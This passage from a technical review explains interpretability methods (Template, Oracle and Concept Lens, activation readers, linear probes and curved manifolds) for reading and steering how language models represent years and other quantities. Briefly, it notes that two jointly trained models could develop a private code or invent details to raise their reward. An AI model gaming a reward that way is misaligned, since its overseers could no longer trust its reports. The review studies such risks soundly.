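where μ is the average over all passages, Σ is the covariance of the vectors, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway. The result is the direction that best separates contexts in which the model is about to say *w* from other contexts. To read a vector, one projects it onto every template and ranks the words by the result.

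Stein's theorem, which Yan and colleagues applied to the J-lens, also applies here. If the vectors followed a normal distribution, the template would equal the average derivative of the probability of saying *w*, which is close to what the J-lens computes for a single token.

Template Lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the J-lens had returned only fragments. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model for the nationality of Swan Lake's composer. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer from Russian to German. They could not get the same change with the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth". On 126 questions with a hidden intermediate concept of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the concept got longer, while Template Lens did about equally well at every length.

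Template Lens works only for words on its list, and adding each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. In early layers it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. When the model's next word was on the list, Template Lens ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few irrelevant words ranked high on many texts, and the researchers removed them.

Oracle Lens doesn't need a list, but it requires training two further models. One, the reconstructor, learns to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. The other, the oracle, learns to propose phrases when given a vector from the model under study. Its first training examples come from breaking such vectors down into a dictionary of phrase vectors. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, then favours phrases *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ for which

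*h* ≈ *c*₁ *r*(*p*₁) + … + *c*ₖ *r*(*p*ₖ), with every *c* ≥ 0.

Here *r*(*p*) is the reconstructor's vector for the phrase *p*. The reconstructor stays fixed during this stage, so the two models can't develop a private code that would raise the oracle's reward.

On Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the vectors, after a rescaling like the one in the template formula. At one point in a faulty program, the model's own continuation was just the next line of code, but the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. At most positions the phrases resembled upcoming text, but at line breaks and full stops they were more often comments on the situation. If this holds for dates, the end of a sentence may be a better place than the middle to look for a year the model has computed. The appendix has no example with a year. In the closest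 one, the model computes 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and the answer is a single digit.

### Concept Lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduced Concept Lens, which generates a few candidates for each vector and then builds a vector for each candidate from the model's own activity. It needs no fixed list or additional models.

Concept Lens generates its candidates from an ordinary J-lens readout. In one example, a sentence describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but reaching it requires the intermediate concept "black hole", and "black" is eighth in the readout. Concept Lens takes tokens from the top 100 as possible beginnings. It inserts each one into a prompt that contains the original text and an instruction to name the concept a model would think of while reading it. The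 model completes each beginning to form a candidate of up to four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 candidates.

To obtain a vector for a candidate *C*, the researchers use a separate prompt that tells the model to remember *C* and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Attention carries traces of *C* into the positions of the Paris sentence, which is otherwise always the same. Let *h*ₜ(*C*) be the vector at position *t* of that sentence and μₜ its average over a set of other concepts. The candidate's vector is

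*v*(*C*) = Σₜ αₜ (*h*ₜ(*C*) − μₜ).

The weights αₜ add up to 1. The researchers set them using 300 words that have their own tokens, giving more weight to positions where the result agrees with the known J-lens vectors.

This vector belongs to one particular layer *c*, while the vector we want to read may come from another layer *s*, where the same concept can have a different direction. The J-lens matrices of the two layers allow a translation, because both map to the final layer. The method looks for the vector *v* at layer *s* that minimises

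‖*J*ₛ*v* − *J*_c*v*(*C*)‖² + λ‖*v*‖².

The first term requires the translated vector to have the same effect on the final layer as the original. The second prevents it from becoming very large in directions that *J*ₛ barely transmits. Finally, the score of *C* is the cosine similarity between norm(*J*ₛ*v*) and norm(*J*ₛ*h*), up to a factor that is the same for every entry. Single tokens are scored by the same rule, so "black hole" is ranked against "black" and the rest of the vocabulary. The probability with which the model proposed a candidate does not affect the candidate's score.

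Gong and colleagues tested the candidate vectors on 500 words that are single tokens in all five models they studied, and so have known J-lens vectors. They forced each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", built a vector from the pieces, and looked for the closest of the 500 known vectors. The closest vector belonged to the correct word for 98.0% to 99.8% of the words, depending on the model. Using only the first piece, or the average of both, gave at most 66.8%. This is good evidence that models rejoin split words. But each word only had to be distinguished from the others on the list, few of which can have been as close to it in meaning as two consecutive years are to each other.

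The main test gave models with 8 to 70 billion parameters 2,400 incomplete sentences, which a model can complete correctly only by first identifying an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. On average, Concept Lens ranked the concept in its top ten for 36.6% of the sentences, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens. Replacing the J-lens with the R-lens raised Concept Lens's result to 54.5%. The R-lens is a variant that calculates the derivatives differently to improve readouts in early layers.

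Most of this gap comes from the choice of candidates. The word list for Template Lens contained only 25.7% of the concepts, even though it was three times as long as the original list. When a concept was on the list, Template Lens ranked it in the top ten in roughly 77% to 91% of cases. Concept Lens also depends heavily on its candidates. With the correct concept added by hand, its J-lens version ranked that concept in the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, compared with 67.5% to 80.8% for Template Lens.

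Because the candidate generator is given the original text, it can identify a concept without the vector. For Qwen3.6-27B, it found the correct concept in 61.7% of cases without the R-lens clue, compared with 43.0% with it. Evidence about the vector must therefore come from the score. To test the score, Gong and colleagues took pairs of sentences that required the same kind of fact about different concepts, then swapped the vectors while keeping the candidates fixed. The concept reached the top ten in 60.5% to 87.0% of cases with the right vector, and in 0.7% to 10.1% with the vector from the other sentence.

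So the score does depend on the vector, but it is less clear how much the vector adds to a good guess from the text. The researchers also ranked candidates by the probability the model assigned them as a continuation of the text, without using the vector. The R-lens version of Concept Lens put the right concept first more often than this ranking did on four of the five models, but by less than two percentage points on the two largest. On the fifth, Qwen3-14B, the text-based ranking was clearly better.

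The success rates also depend on how many layers are searched and how the sentences are worded. A sentence counts as a success if the concept reaches the top ten at any layer in a range of 26 to 52 layers. At a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the range where its readouts are richest, the J-lens version found 1.1% of the concepts and the R-lens version 2.8%. At the same layer, the output of the publicly available Oracle Lens mentioned 2.2%. With some of the sentences rephrased as questions or instructions, the success rate was between 0.3% and 4.2% for Qwen3-14B but stayed above 40% for Gemma-3-12B. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

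To see whether the model uses the vectors, Gong and colleagues replaced one concept with another. If *v*(*C*) and *v*(*D*) have length 1, the change is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*(*C*)) *v*(*C*) + *b* · *v*(*D*).

The strength *b* is measured on the sentence that actually requires *D*, so unlike in the J-lens swap, it does not depend on how strongly *C* was present. After the replacement, the answer that fits *D* was among the model's ten most probable answers in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, it was in the top ten and the original answer was not. The same happened in 1.4% to 9.8% of trials with Template Lens and in at most 1.6% with random directions added. These results support a causal role for the vectors, though entering the top ten is a much weaker requirement than becoming the model's answer.

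The three methods also differ greatly in how much computing time they need. Gong and colleagues compared them on Qwen3.6-27B in hours on an A100, a common data-centre processor, assuming that a J-lens was already available.

| Method | Preparation | Layers covered | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 0.05–0.1 hours | 52 | 4.4 seconds |
| Template Lens | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for writing the passages | 52 | 0.56 seconds |
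| Oracle Lens | 2,000–4,000 hours (extrapolated from trial runs) | 1 | 5.1 seconds |

### Having a language model describe the vector

A language model can write text of any length, so another approach is to give it the vector and ask what it encodes. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, do this without training a new model. They run a model on the original text and copy a vector from its activations. They then run a model on a different prompt that requests a description, and insert the copied vector into that model's activations. For a year, the prompt could end with "The year is", and the model could write 198 and then 7, so the year would not need its own token.

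It is hard to tell whether the description comes from the vector. Gong and colleagues report that *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), by a different group, found that familiar word associations can override what the inserted vector encodes. The group reduced this bias by using a contrast between outputs to adjust the model's scores. If a story moved the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1987, a biased description might well give 1989. In two related studies, researchers inserted concepts into models' activations and asked the models to report on them. Lindsey (2026) found that the models detected these concepts unreliably and that success depended on the layer and strength of the insertion. Singh and colleagues (2026) found that the results changed with the wording of the prompt, and that the models had trouble distinguishing a change in their activations from a change in the text.

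Training can make a model better at describing vectors in words. Activation oracles, from 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about vectors from another model. Natural-language autoencoders, from 2026, consist of two models trained together. One describes a vector in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the vector from that description. Leaving out too much makes the vector harder to rebuild, so the training rewards informative descriptions.

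However, informative text can still be false. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the two models can adapt to each other. The describing model may invent details that are not in the vector, and the rebuilding model may learn to use them. The researchers suspect that Oracle Lens confabulates less because its reconstructor stays fixed, but they don't measure this directly. Oracle Lens also recovers considerably less of the original vector.

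The comparison of an autoencoder with the J-lens can't show how often the descriptions are wrong. An automated investigator used one tool or the other to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six conversations. With the J-lens, it scored about as well as with the autoencoder on four conversations and clearly worse on two. But an earlier study had used the autoencoder to establish the correct answers. Two of the conversations involved particular numbers. In one, a calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and in the other, the model kept writing 48 after deriving 24. The scores covered claims about the model's reasoning as a whole, so they don't measure how accurately either tool reads a number.

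### Telling 1986 from 1987

Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report testing their multi-token methods on years or dates. The 2,400 clozes fall into thirteen subject categories, none of which is for dates or numbers, and the word list that Gong and colleagues compiled for Template Lens contains only alphabetic entries. We can therefore only infer how well these methods would work on years.

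There are only 1,000 years from 1000 to 1999, so one could skip the guessing stage of Concept Lens and score them all. Template Lens would need passages for each year, or 200,000 in total at the 200 per entry that Gong and colleagues used. The guessing stage as designed is less suitable for years. In Qwen3, the first token of a year is just the digit 1, which the model would have to extend to a full year with little guidance from the vector. The four digits would also use up the four-token limit, and a separate token for the space before them would exceed it.

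Telling the candidates apart is harder. Gong and colleagues tested 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". They counted a pair as correct only if each concept scored higher than the other on the sentence that required it. Concept Lens got between 19 and 26 pairs right, depending on the model, compared with about nine for random guessing. Years such as 1986 and 1987 are probably harder to tell apart than black holes and black coffee, because they also share a decade and most of their associations.

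We can estimate how much more precise the vectors would have to be. Gong and colleagues show that if the unwanted variation in a candidate's vector is *r* times as large as the part that represents the concept, with *r* below 1, then scaling both the vector and the concept's true direction to length 1 leaves them at most 2*r* apart. Two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity *q* are √(2 − 2*q*) apart. A candidate's vector is certain to be closer to its own concept than to another if its error is less than half that distance, which requires

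*r* < √(2 − 2*q*) / 4.

For unrelated words, *q* is about 0 and *r* can be as large as 0.35. If 1986 and 1987 had a similarity of 0.98, a figure chosen only for illustration, *r* would have to be below 0.05. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because large errors do little harm if they don't point towards a competitor. In a related check on three of the models, the candidate vectors had a typical cosine similarity of only 0.34 to 0.45 with the correct token's direction, but the correct token was nearly always among the ten closest in the whole vocabulary. But with a thousand years as candidates, almost every year has close competitors on both sides.

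Training a model to describe vectors runs into the same problem. If the vectors for 1986 and 1987 have a similarity of 0.98, the 1986 vector can account for 0.98², or 96%, of what the 1987 vector accounts for. A reward for reconstruction then increases only slightly when the model gets the last digit right, and "a year in the late 1980s" may score almost as well.

Template Lens has a further weakness if a model represents years along a single direction *d*. Let *m* be the middle year on the list and *g* the part of the average vector that all years share. For the year *y*, the average is then μ(*y*) = μ + *g* + (*y* − *m*) · *d*. If we insert this into the formula for the template and project *h* onto it, we get

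score(*y*) = *A* + (*y* − *m*) · *B*,

where *A* and *B* depend on *h* but not on *y*. This is a straight line, so the highest score always goes to the earliest or the latest year on the list, even if *h* encodes 1987 perfectly. Concept Lens could avoid this because it compares directions instead of projections. The direction of *g* + (*y* − *m*) · *d* turns gradually as *y* increases, and it matches that of *h* best at the right year, as long as the rest of *h* doesn't interfere. The comparison depends on the shared part *g*. If we subtracted the average over all years to make them easier to tell apart, every year after the middle one would have the same direction.

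A readout may name the correct year even when the vector it reads doesn't represent that year. When a model processes a question about whether Mozart was alive in 1760, its vectors probably encode Mozart. A language model that describes such a vector could recognise Mozart and supply 1756, his birth year, from its own knowledge. Concept Lens could make a similar mistake, because its vector for 1756 may include an association with Mozart. Template Lens would have this problem too, because many of the passages leading up to 1986 would be about Chernobyl, and the template could represent the disaster instead of the year.

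A fair test would use invented people and events. The text could say that a woman was 31 in 2018, so that the model has to work out her birth year, 1987, and other versions could change only her age. Researchers could then compare the readout's error in years with that of a guess based on the text alone. The same examples would pair many vectors with known years, so researchers could also use them to fit a single direction for the year. That would be much simpler than building a separate vector for each of a thousand candidate years.

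## Directions along which a year can be read and changed

A linear probe needs neither a token for the year nor a list of candidates. Researchers collect vectors whose years they know, then fit a weighted sum of each vector's components to approximate its year as closely as possible. Because the labels are numbers, how the tokenizer splits 1987 doesn't matter. But a probe can detect only what its labels describe. A vocabulary readout may reveal a concept nobody was looking for, while a probe for years returns a year for every vector, even if the vector doesn't encode one.

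### Fitting a direction

Let *A* be a table with one vector per row, and let *y* be the list of years, with the average subtracted from both. The usual method, ridge regression, chooses the weights *w* that minimise

‖*y* − *Aw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the examples. The solution is

*w* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *A*ᵀ*y*.

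Suppose four texts have the two-dimensional vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the years 1990, 1970, 1930 and 1910. The average year is 1950, so *y* = (40, 20, −20, −40). Then *A*ᵀ*A* is 4*I* and *A*ᵀ*y* is (120, 40). Without a penalty, *w* is (30, 10), and the prediction for a vector (*a*, *b*) is

year = 1950 + 30*a* + 10*b*.

This gives the right year for all four texts and predicts 1987 for a new vector (0.8, 1.3). With λ = 1, the weights shrink to (24, 8) and the prediction drops to about 1980, closer to the average. Researchers usually choose λ by testing the probe on examples left out of the fit.

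The vector (1.3, −0.2) also gives 1987, because the probe's output depends only on the vector's position along the direction (3, 1). Moving the vector perpendicular to that direction doesn't change the output. In a model with thousands of dimensions, there are many such perpendicular directions, which can encode other information.

### Dates of people, works and news

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted such probes to names and titles instead of written years. They used about 37,500 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,300 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,400 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each through Llama 2 and the smaller Pythia models and took the vector at its last token. For Mozart, a perfect probe would return 1791, the year he died.

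They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average date. A perfect probe scores 1, and a useless one scores 0 or less. These are the scores on names held out from the fit, at 60% of the network's depth:

| Model | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
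| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the date before giving the name made little difference, so the models seem to recall something about the date even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A headline's date was easier to read from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word. This fits the impression from Oracle Lens that the vectors at full stops tend to describe the whole situation.

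The probes are less precise than their scores suggest. If the works were spread evenly over their 70 years, an *R*² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years, and if the headlines were spread evenly over theirs, 0.746 would mean about a year and a half. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment on the historical figures with Llama 2 7B and obtained nearly the same *R*², but the median error was 95 years. None of these probes could reliably distinguish 1986 from 1987, though some of the error may arise because the model hasn't learned the dates.

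A probe could also succeed without any timeline in the model if the model had a separate feature for each century and the probe multiplied each feature by that century's average date. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without a whole century of people, a decade of works or a year of headlines, then used them to date the missing items. They measured the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to an item's true date than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. For Llama 2 70B, leaving items out raised this share only from 0.115 to 0.119 for people, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. A probe trained without a century would have no weight for that century's feature, so the result counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that features for overlapping periods could still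 produce the result.

They also found single neurons that track time. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B correlates with release dates at 0.77. They held its activity at various values while the model completed statements that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19". Llama 2 writes years digit by digit, so the next token gives the decade, and changing the neuron's activity changed the predicted decade for all three works. The neuron may also have a role besides dating. When the researchers switched it off, only two of the ten tokens that became hardest to predict were digits of a year, and many of the others began the title of a song or album.

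### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions along which they could change the year that a model states. They asked four models, including Llama 2 13B, questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the vector at the last token of the name. They then trained a probe to predict the model's own answer from this vector, whether or not that answer was correct.

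They used partial least squares, which finds the direction whose values vary most closely with the labels. The first direction is *A*ᵀ*y*, scaled to length 1. The method then removes what this direction accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder, so *k* rounds give a *k*-dimensional subspace. Principal component analysis (PCA), the more common way to find a small subspace, ignores the labels and picks the directions in which the vectors vary most.

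In Llama 2 13B, whose vectors have 5,120 dimensions, seven partial least squares components predicted the stated birth year with an *R*² of 0.91. Four components gave at least 95% of that score, and two gave at least 80%. When the researchers shuffled the years among the people or replaced the vectors with random ones, they found no predictive subspace. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did about as well as the 13B model, while Falcon 7B reached an *R*² of 0.75. The researchers report that they needed between 2 and 17 dimensions with partial least squares, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had needed 50 to 100 with PCA.

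For the intervention, they added a multiple of one direction *u* to the vectors at and around the name, in five neighbouring layers:

*h*′ = *h* + α*u*.

α varied over the range that occurs naturally in the training examples. Along the fifth component, increasing α moved Karl Popper's stated year of birth from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Decreasing it moved the year back to 1880. The stated year often stayed the same for several steps and then jumped. For 100 people outside the set used to find the directions, the average Spearman correlation between α and the stated year was 0.84. This correlation compares only rank orders, so it shows that the year tended to rise with α but not by how much.

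The component that best predicted the year was not the best one for changing it. For Popper, the first component had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the fifth, and gave 1619 at some negative settings. In general, the direction used to read a property can differ from the direction in which the vector moves when that property changes. Suppose a vector has two entries, (year + *n*, *n*), where *n* is some other property. The weights (1, −1) then give the year exactly, but adding (1, −1) to the vector raises the encoded year by two and lowers *n* by one. If the year and *n* are uncorrelated in the examples, partial least squares would find (1, 0), which changes only the year. Among real people, birth year is correlated with nationality, occupation and much else, so the direction found by partial least squares is likely to include some of these properties too.

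This may help explain the side effects. Heinzerling and Inui moved Llama 2 13B's representations of people along the birth-year direction and then asked the model when those people had died. The stated year of death moved as well, with an average correlation of 0.68. This may not be an error, because someone born fifty years later would probably also have died later. But the researchers found similar effects between properties with much weaker links, such as population and elevation. Averaged over all properties, the correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the two figures were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may largely use one small-to-large scale for many quantities, and that the larger model also has directions for particular properties.

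### Decodable, monotonic and linear

The word "linear" can refer either to how researchers read the year or to how the model lays it out. Each year *y* has a typical vector *h*(*y*). The year is decodable if some function recovers *y* from *h*(*y*), and linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the vector's entries is enough. The encoding is monotonic if the position along some direction always increases from one year to the next, even if the steps differ in size. It is linear if the vectors lie on a straight line and all the steps are equal, so that *h*(*y*) = *r* + *y* · *d* for fixed vectors *r* and *d*.

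A high probe score establishes only the first of these. Let *t* be the number of centuries since 1900, and suppose the model encodes it as the vector (*t*, *t*²). The first component gives the year exactly, so a linear probe would score 1, but the vectors lie on a parabola. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their linear probes with small neural networks, which did no better overall and were clearly worse on headlines with Llama 2 7B. They took this as strong evidence for linear representation, but added that it might show only linear decodability, which is the safer conclusion. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curve to the release dates of the same works in Llama 2 7B.

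Heinzerling and Inui set out to test the second claim. They define a representation as monotonic if its vectors differ along a single direction, in the same order as the values. Taken literally, this would mean that two people's vectors differ only in their years of birth, so the experiment tests the weaker claim that moving a vector along the direction moves the answer the same way. Their results for other properties show why this doesn't imply that equal steps change the answer by equal amounts. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. Moving its vector along the population direction raised this to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, and moving it the other way lowered it to 12,000. Heinzerling and Inui describe the vectors as apparently monotonic in this direction, but not linear.

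One can test the spacing more directly by averaging the vectors for each written year and comparing the steps *h*(*y* + 1) − *h*(*y*). *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines such steps for the years 1990 to 2024, in five languages and three date formats. If the steps mostly point the same way, their shared direction leads forward in time. A linear encoding would also require them to have the same length. The study also fits a linear readout to the years, but with only 35 averaged vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, such a readout can match almost any labels. A high score would therefore be informative only if it were measured on years left out of the fit.

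The choice of method can also make unequal steps look equal. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models numbers close to successive powers of ten and measured how the gaps between these groups grew. In their measure, a growth factor of 10 means that consecutive numbers are evenly spaced, and a factor of 1 means that the scale is logarithmic, with 10, 100 and 1,000 the same distance apart. The factors were between 0.54 and 1.33 with PCA and between 1.15 and 14.87 with partial least squares. The two sets of results come partly from different layers, but the comparison suggests that a method fitted to the labels tends to pick directions whose spacing matches them.

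AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a logarithmic scale looks straight over a short range, which may be why earlier studies found linear effects. Between 1900 and 2000, for example, the logarithmic midpoint is 1949.4, which a probe could hardly distinguish from the linear midpoint of 1950. Between 1000 and 2000, the logarithmic midpoint is 1414 and the linear one is 1500, so the difference would be obvious. The scale need not start at year zero. *The Other Mind* (2025) fitted linear probes to models that were judging how similar two written years are. The logarithmic distance between the years was more prominent in early layers, and distance from a reference year was more prominent in deeper ones.

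### What a good score can hide

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives as one standard reason for doubting a probe that a sufficiently flexible one can learn the task itself, using the vector only to identify each name. The studies of dates guard against this fairly well. Their probes are linear and predict dates for names they were not trained on, and Heinzerling and Inui found no predictive subspace when they shuffled the labels. These checks rule out plain memorisation, but they don't show that the model has already put the dates in order, because the probe could still be working out a date from other facts in the vector.

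The model may also never use the information that a probe recovers. Probes alone can't show whether it does, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, and *More than Correlation* (2023) raised the same question about probes that recover the coordinates of cities. The best way to test this is with an intervention, such as the one on Karl Popper's birth year. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) extended the approach to comparisons. It used partial least squares to find subspaces for birth years and other properties, and moving a vector within them reversed the models' answers more often than moving it in a random direction. These experiments show that the directions can affect the answers, but it is harder to show that the year itself is responsible, because an added vector may also carry correlated properties.

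The objection that most changed how the early results are interpreted is that the vectors may encode facts correlated with a year rather than the year itself. For example, the vector for Blanche of Castile may encode that she was a medieval queen, which is enough for a rough date. Barenholtz tested how far such associations go by replacing the language model with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from which words occur together, without processing the name in context. Averaging the vectors for the words in a person's name gave an *R*² of 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. Using one static vector for each person's Wikipedia article gave 0.80, almost the same as the 0.82 of Llama 2 7B on the same people.

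Nearly all of the variation in this dataset is between centuries, so a predictor given only the century of death reaches an *R*² of 1.00 after rounding. The predictions from Llama 2 7B had a correlation with the true years of only 0.12 within a century and 0.02 within a decade. The probe therefore mostly sorts people into centuries and gives very little information about who died first within one.

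Barenholtz also ran a harder version of the held-out test, dividing the deaths into five periods with equal numbers of people and leaving out one period at a time. The *R*² for Llama 2 7B dropped from 0.78 to 0.19. This is consistent with the earlier test, which measured relative closeness and usually had known centuries on both sides of the missing one. Leaving out a fifth of the dataset creates a bigger gap, and *R*² also penalises predictions that are in the right order but shifted by many years. Still, the static vectors all scored below zero, so the language model may have some ordering of periods that they lack.

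How much credit the model deserves depends on what one compares it with. Garg proposes measuring the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

share = (probe *R*² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score we can get from a simpler source of information, and the ceiling is the score we can get from everything the model receives. If we set the ceiling to 1 and use Barenholtz's best word-based score, 0.65, as the floor, Llama 2 7B achieves about half of the possible improvement. If we use the 0.80 from the article vectors as the floor instead, it achieves at most a tenth.

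The second floor is arguably too strict, because each article vector is already matched to a person, while the language model has to work out who is meant from a few tokens. The model could also represent the date even though the article vectors succeed, since it may well build that representation from exactly this kind of association. But their success does show that the *R*² for historical figures can't be used to distinguish a timeline from a collection of facts about eras. Barenholtz did not test the works or the headlines. These cover much shorter periods, so a probe can't score highly on them just by recognising the century.

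### One direction for all years?

A single probe could read birth years, release dates and years written in the text if they all lay along the same direction. Existing tests only partly address whether they do.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one kind of item left out, such as books, and then used each probe to date the missing kind. For historical figures, the error hardly changed. For works, the error based on relative closeness rose from 0.159 to 0.271 in Llama 2 70B, but the predicted dates were still in roughly the right order. They suspect that the predictions shifted because books, films and songs are distributed differently over time. If so, the different kinds of work would share a direction, but each would need its own offset.

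Changing a model's activations along birth-year directions also affects the years of death it gives. This suggests that the two properties share part of their representation, but the shared part may have nothing to do with time. The correlation of 0.68 is only a little higher than the average of 0.58 for side effects, which includes pairs of properties such as longitude and population. A general scale from small to large would explain most of the effect.

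For years written in the text, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo 2 7B that affects the tense of the following verb. In early layers, this direction also worked with four-digit numbers that were not years, so it too could be a general number scale, at least at first, before the model processes the number as a year.

Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Heinzerling and Inui report applying a direction fitted to people to release dates or written years. One test would fit a direction to birth years, refit only the starting point and scale for release dates, and then check whether moving a song's representation along that direction changes the release year the model gives without changing its other answers about the song. This would be better than comparing the angles between separately fitted directions, because two different sets of weights can read the same year equally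 well even if they also pick up different correlated facts.

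## Quantities laid out along curves rather than straight lines

A probe can score well whether the vectors for successive years lie on a line or a curve. The shape matters when we want to move a vector from one year to another or explain how a model compares two values.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes the possible shapes in general terms. It treats a quantity as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, the values could be the years 1900 to 1999, and the distance could be the number of years between them. The model gives each value *z* its own vector φ(*z*), which changes continuously with *z*. Together these vectors form the representation manifold. For years, the manifold is a curve with two ends, and a straight line is a special case. For days of the year, it is a closed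 loop, because 31 December is followed by 1 January.

### What a model gains by bending a scale

One advantage of a curve is that it can fit values farther apart in the same space. Models rescale vectors before each layer uses them, so a model can't easily separate values by making some vectors much longer than others. Suppose all the vectors have to lie within a distance of 1 from some central point. If 100 values are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 2/99, or about 0.020, apart. On a circle of radius 1, they are 2 sin(π/100), or about 0.063, apart, about three times as far. If the values are the years 1900 to 1999, a full circle would put 1999 next to 1900. A semicircle keeps the two ends apart and still gives a gap of about 0.032.

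Further dimensions leave space for further bends. For an angle *t*, take

φ(*t*) = (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 3*t*, sin 3*t*) / √2.

These vectors all have length 1, and 100 evenly spaced values are now about 0.14 apart. But distant values can look related. Two vectors whose angles differ by Δ have a cosine similarity of (cos Δ + cos 3Δ)/2, which is −0.25 at 60° but rises to +0.25 at 120°. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found the same rebound when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. They call it ringing, and argue that rippled curves are the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring values distinguishable.

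Modell and colleagues suggest another advantage. Each layer reads vectors largely through weighted sums of their components. On a straight scale, no such sum can single out the 1960s, just as no token's score can peak at 1987. But if the vector also contains the square of the year, as in (*t*, *t*²), the weights 2*a* and −1 give

2*at* − *t*² = *a*² − (*t* − *a*)²,

which peaks at *t* = *a*. A later layer can then respond to any year it needs. Higher powers allow more complicated responses. If all the vectors must have length 1, a curve that makes every polynomial up to degree *p* readable in this way takes up *p* + 2 dimensions.

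Curved representations are a problem for steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. For example, the years 1900 to 2000 might lie on a semicircle, with 1900 at (1, 0), 1950 at (0, 1) and 2000 at (−1, 0), and the model might read the year from the angle. Steering in a straight line from 1900 to 2000 would then move the vector along the diameter. The angle would stay at 1900 while the vector shrank to zero, then jump to 2000, so the model would never read 1950 or any other year in between.

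Pushing harder in one fixed direction doesn't help either. At 1900 the curve heads in the direction (0, 1), but the angle of (1, α) only approaches 1950 as α grows, and never gets past it. Short moves do little harm, since the midpoint between 1980 and 1990 is only about 1% closer to the centre than the curve. For longer ones, the added vector has to follow the curve:

*h*′ = *h* − φ(old year) + φ(new year).

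### Rings for weekdays and an arc for the twentieth century

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) were among the first to find curved representations in language models not built to produce them. They looked for representations that need more than one dimension, excluding those that split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for dog breeds. A ring passes both tests, because a point's horizontal position on it restricts its vertical position.

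Their search used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features. They grouped features that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and examined the result with PCA. In GPT-2, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a ring, as did weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for the two tests.

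To test whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and the same for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle, moved the vector to another day's position in that plane, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer to match the new day almost as effectively as inserting the whole vector from a question about that day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers followed the position's angle around the circle.

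GPT-2 has rings for both weekdays and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions, about as many as it would have by guessing. So the presence of a ring does not prove that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues did not intervene on the years, so they showed only how the years are arranged.

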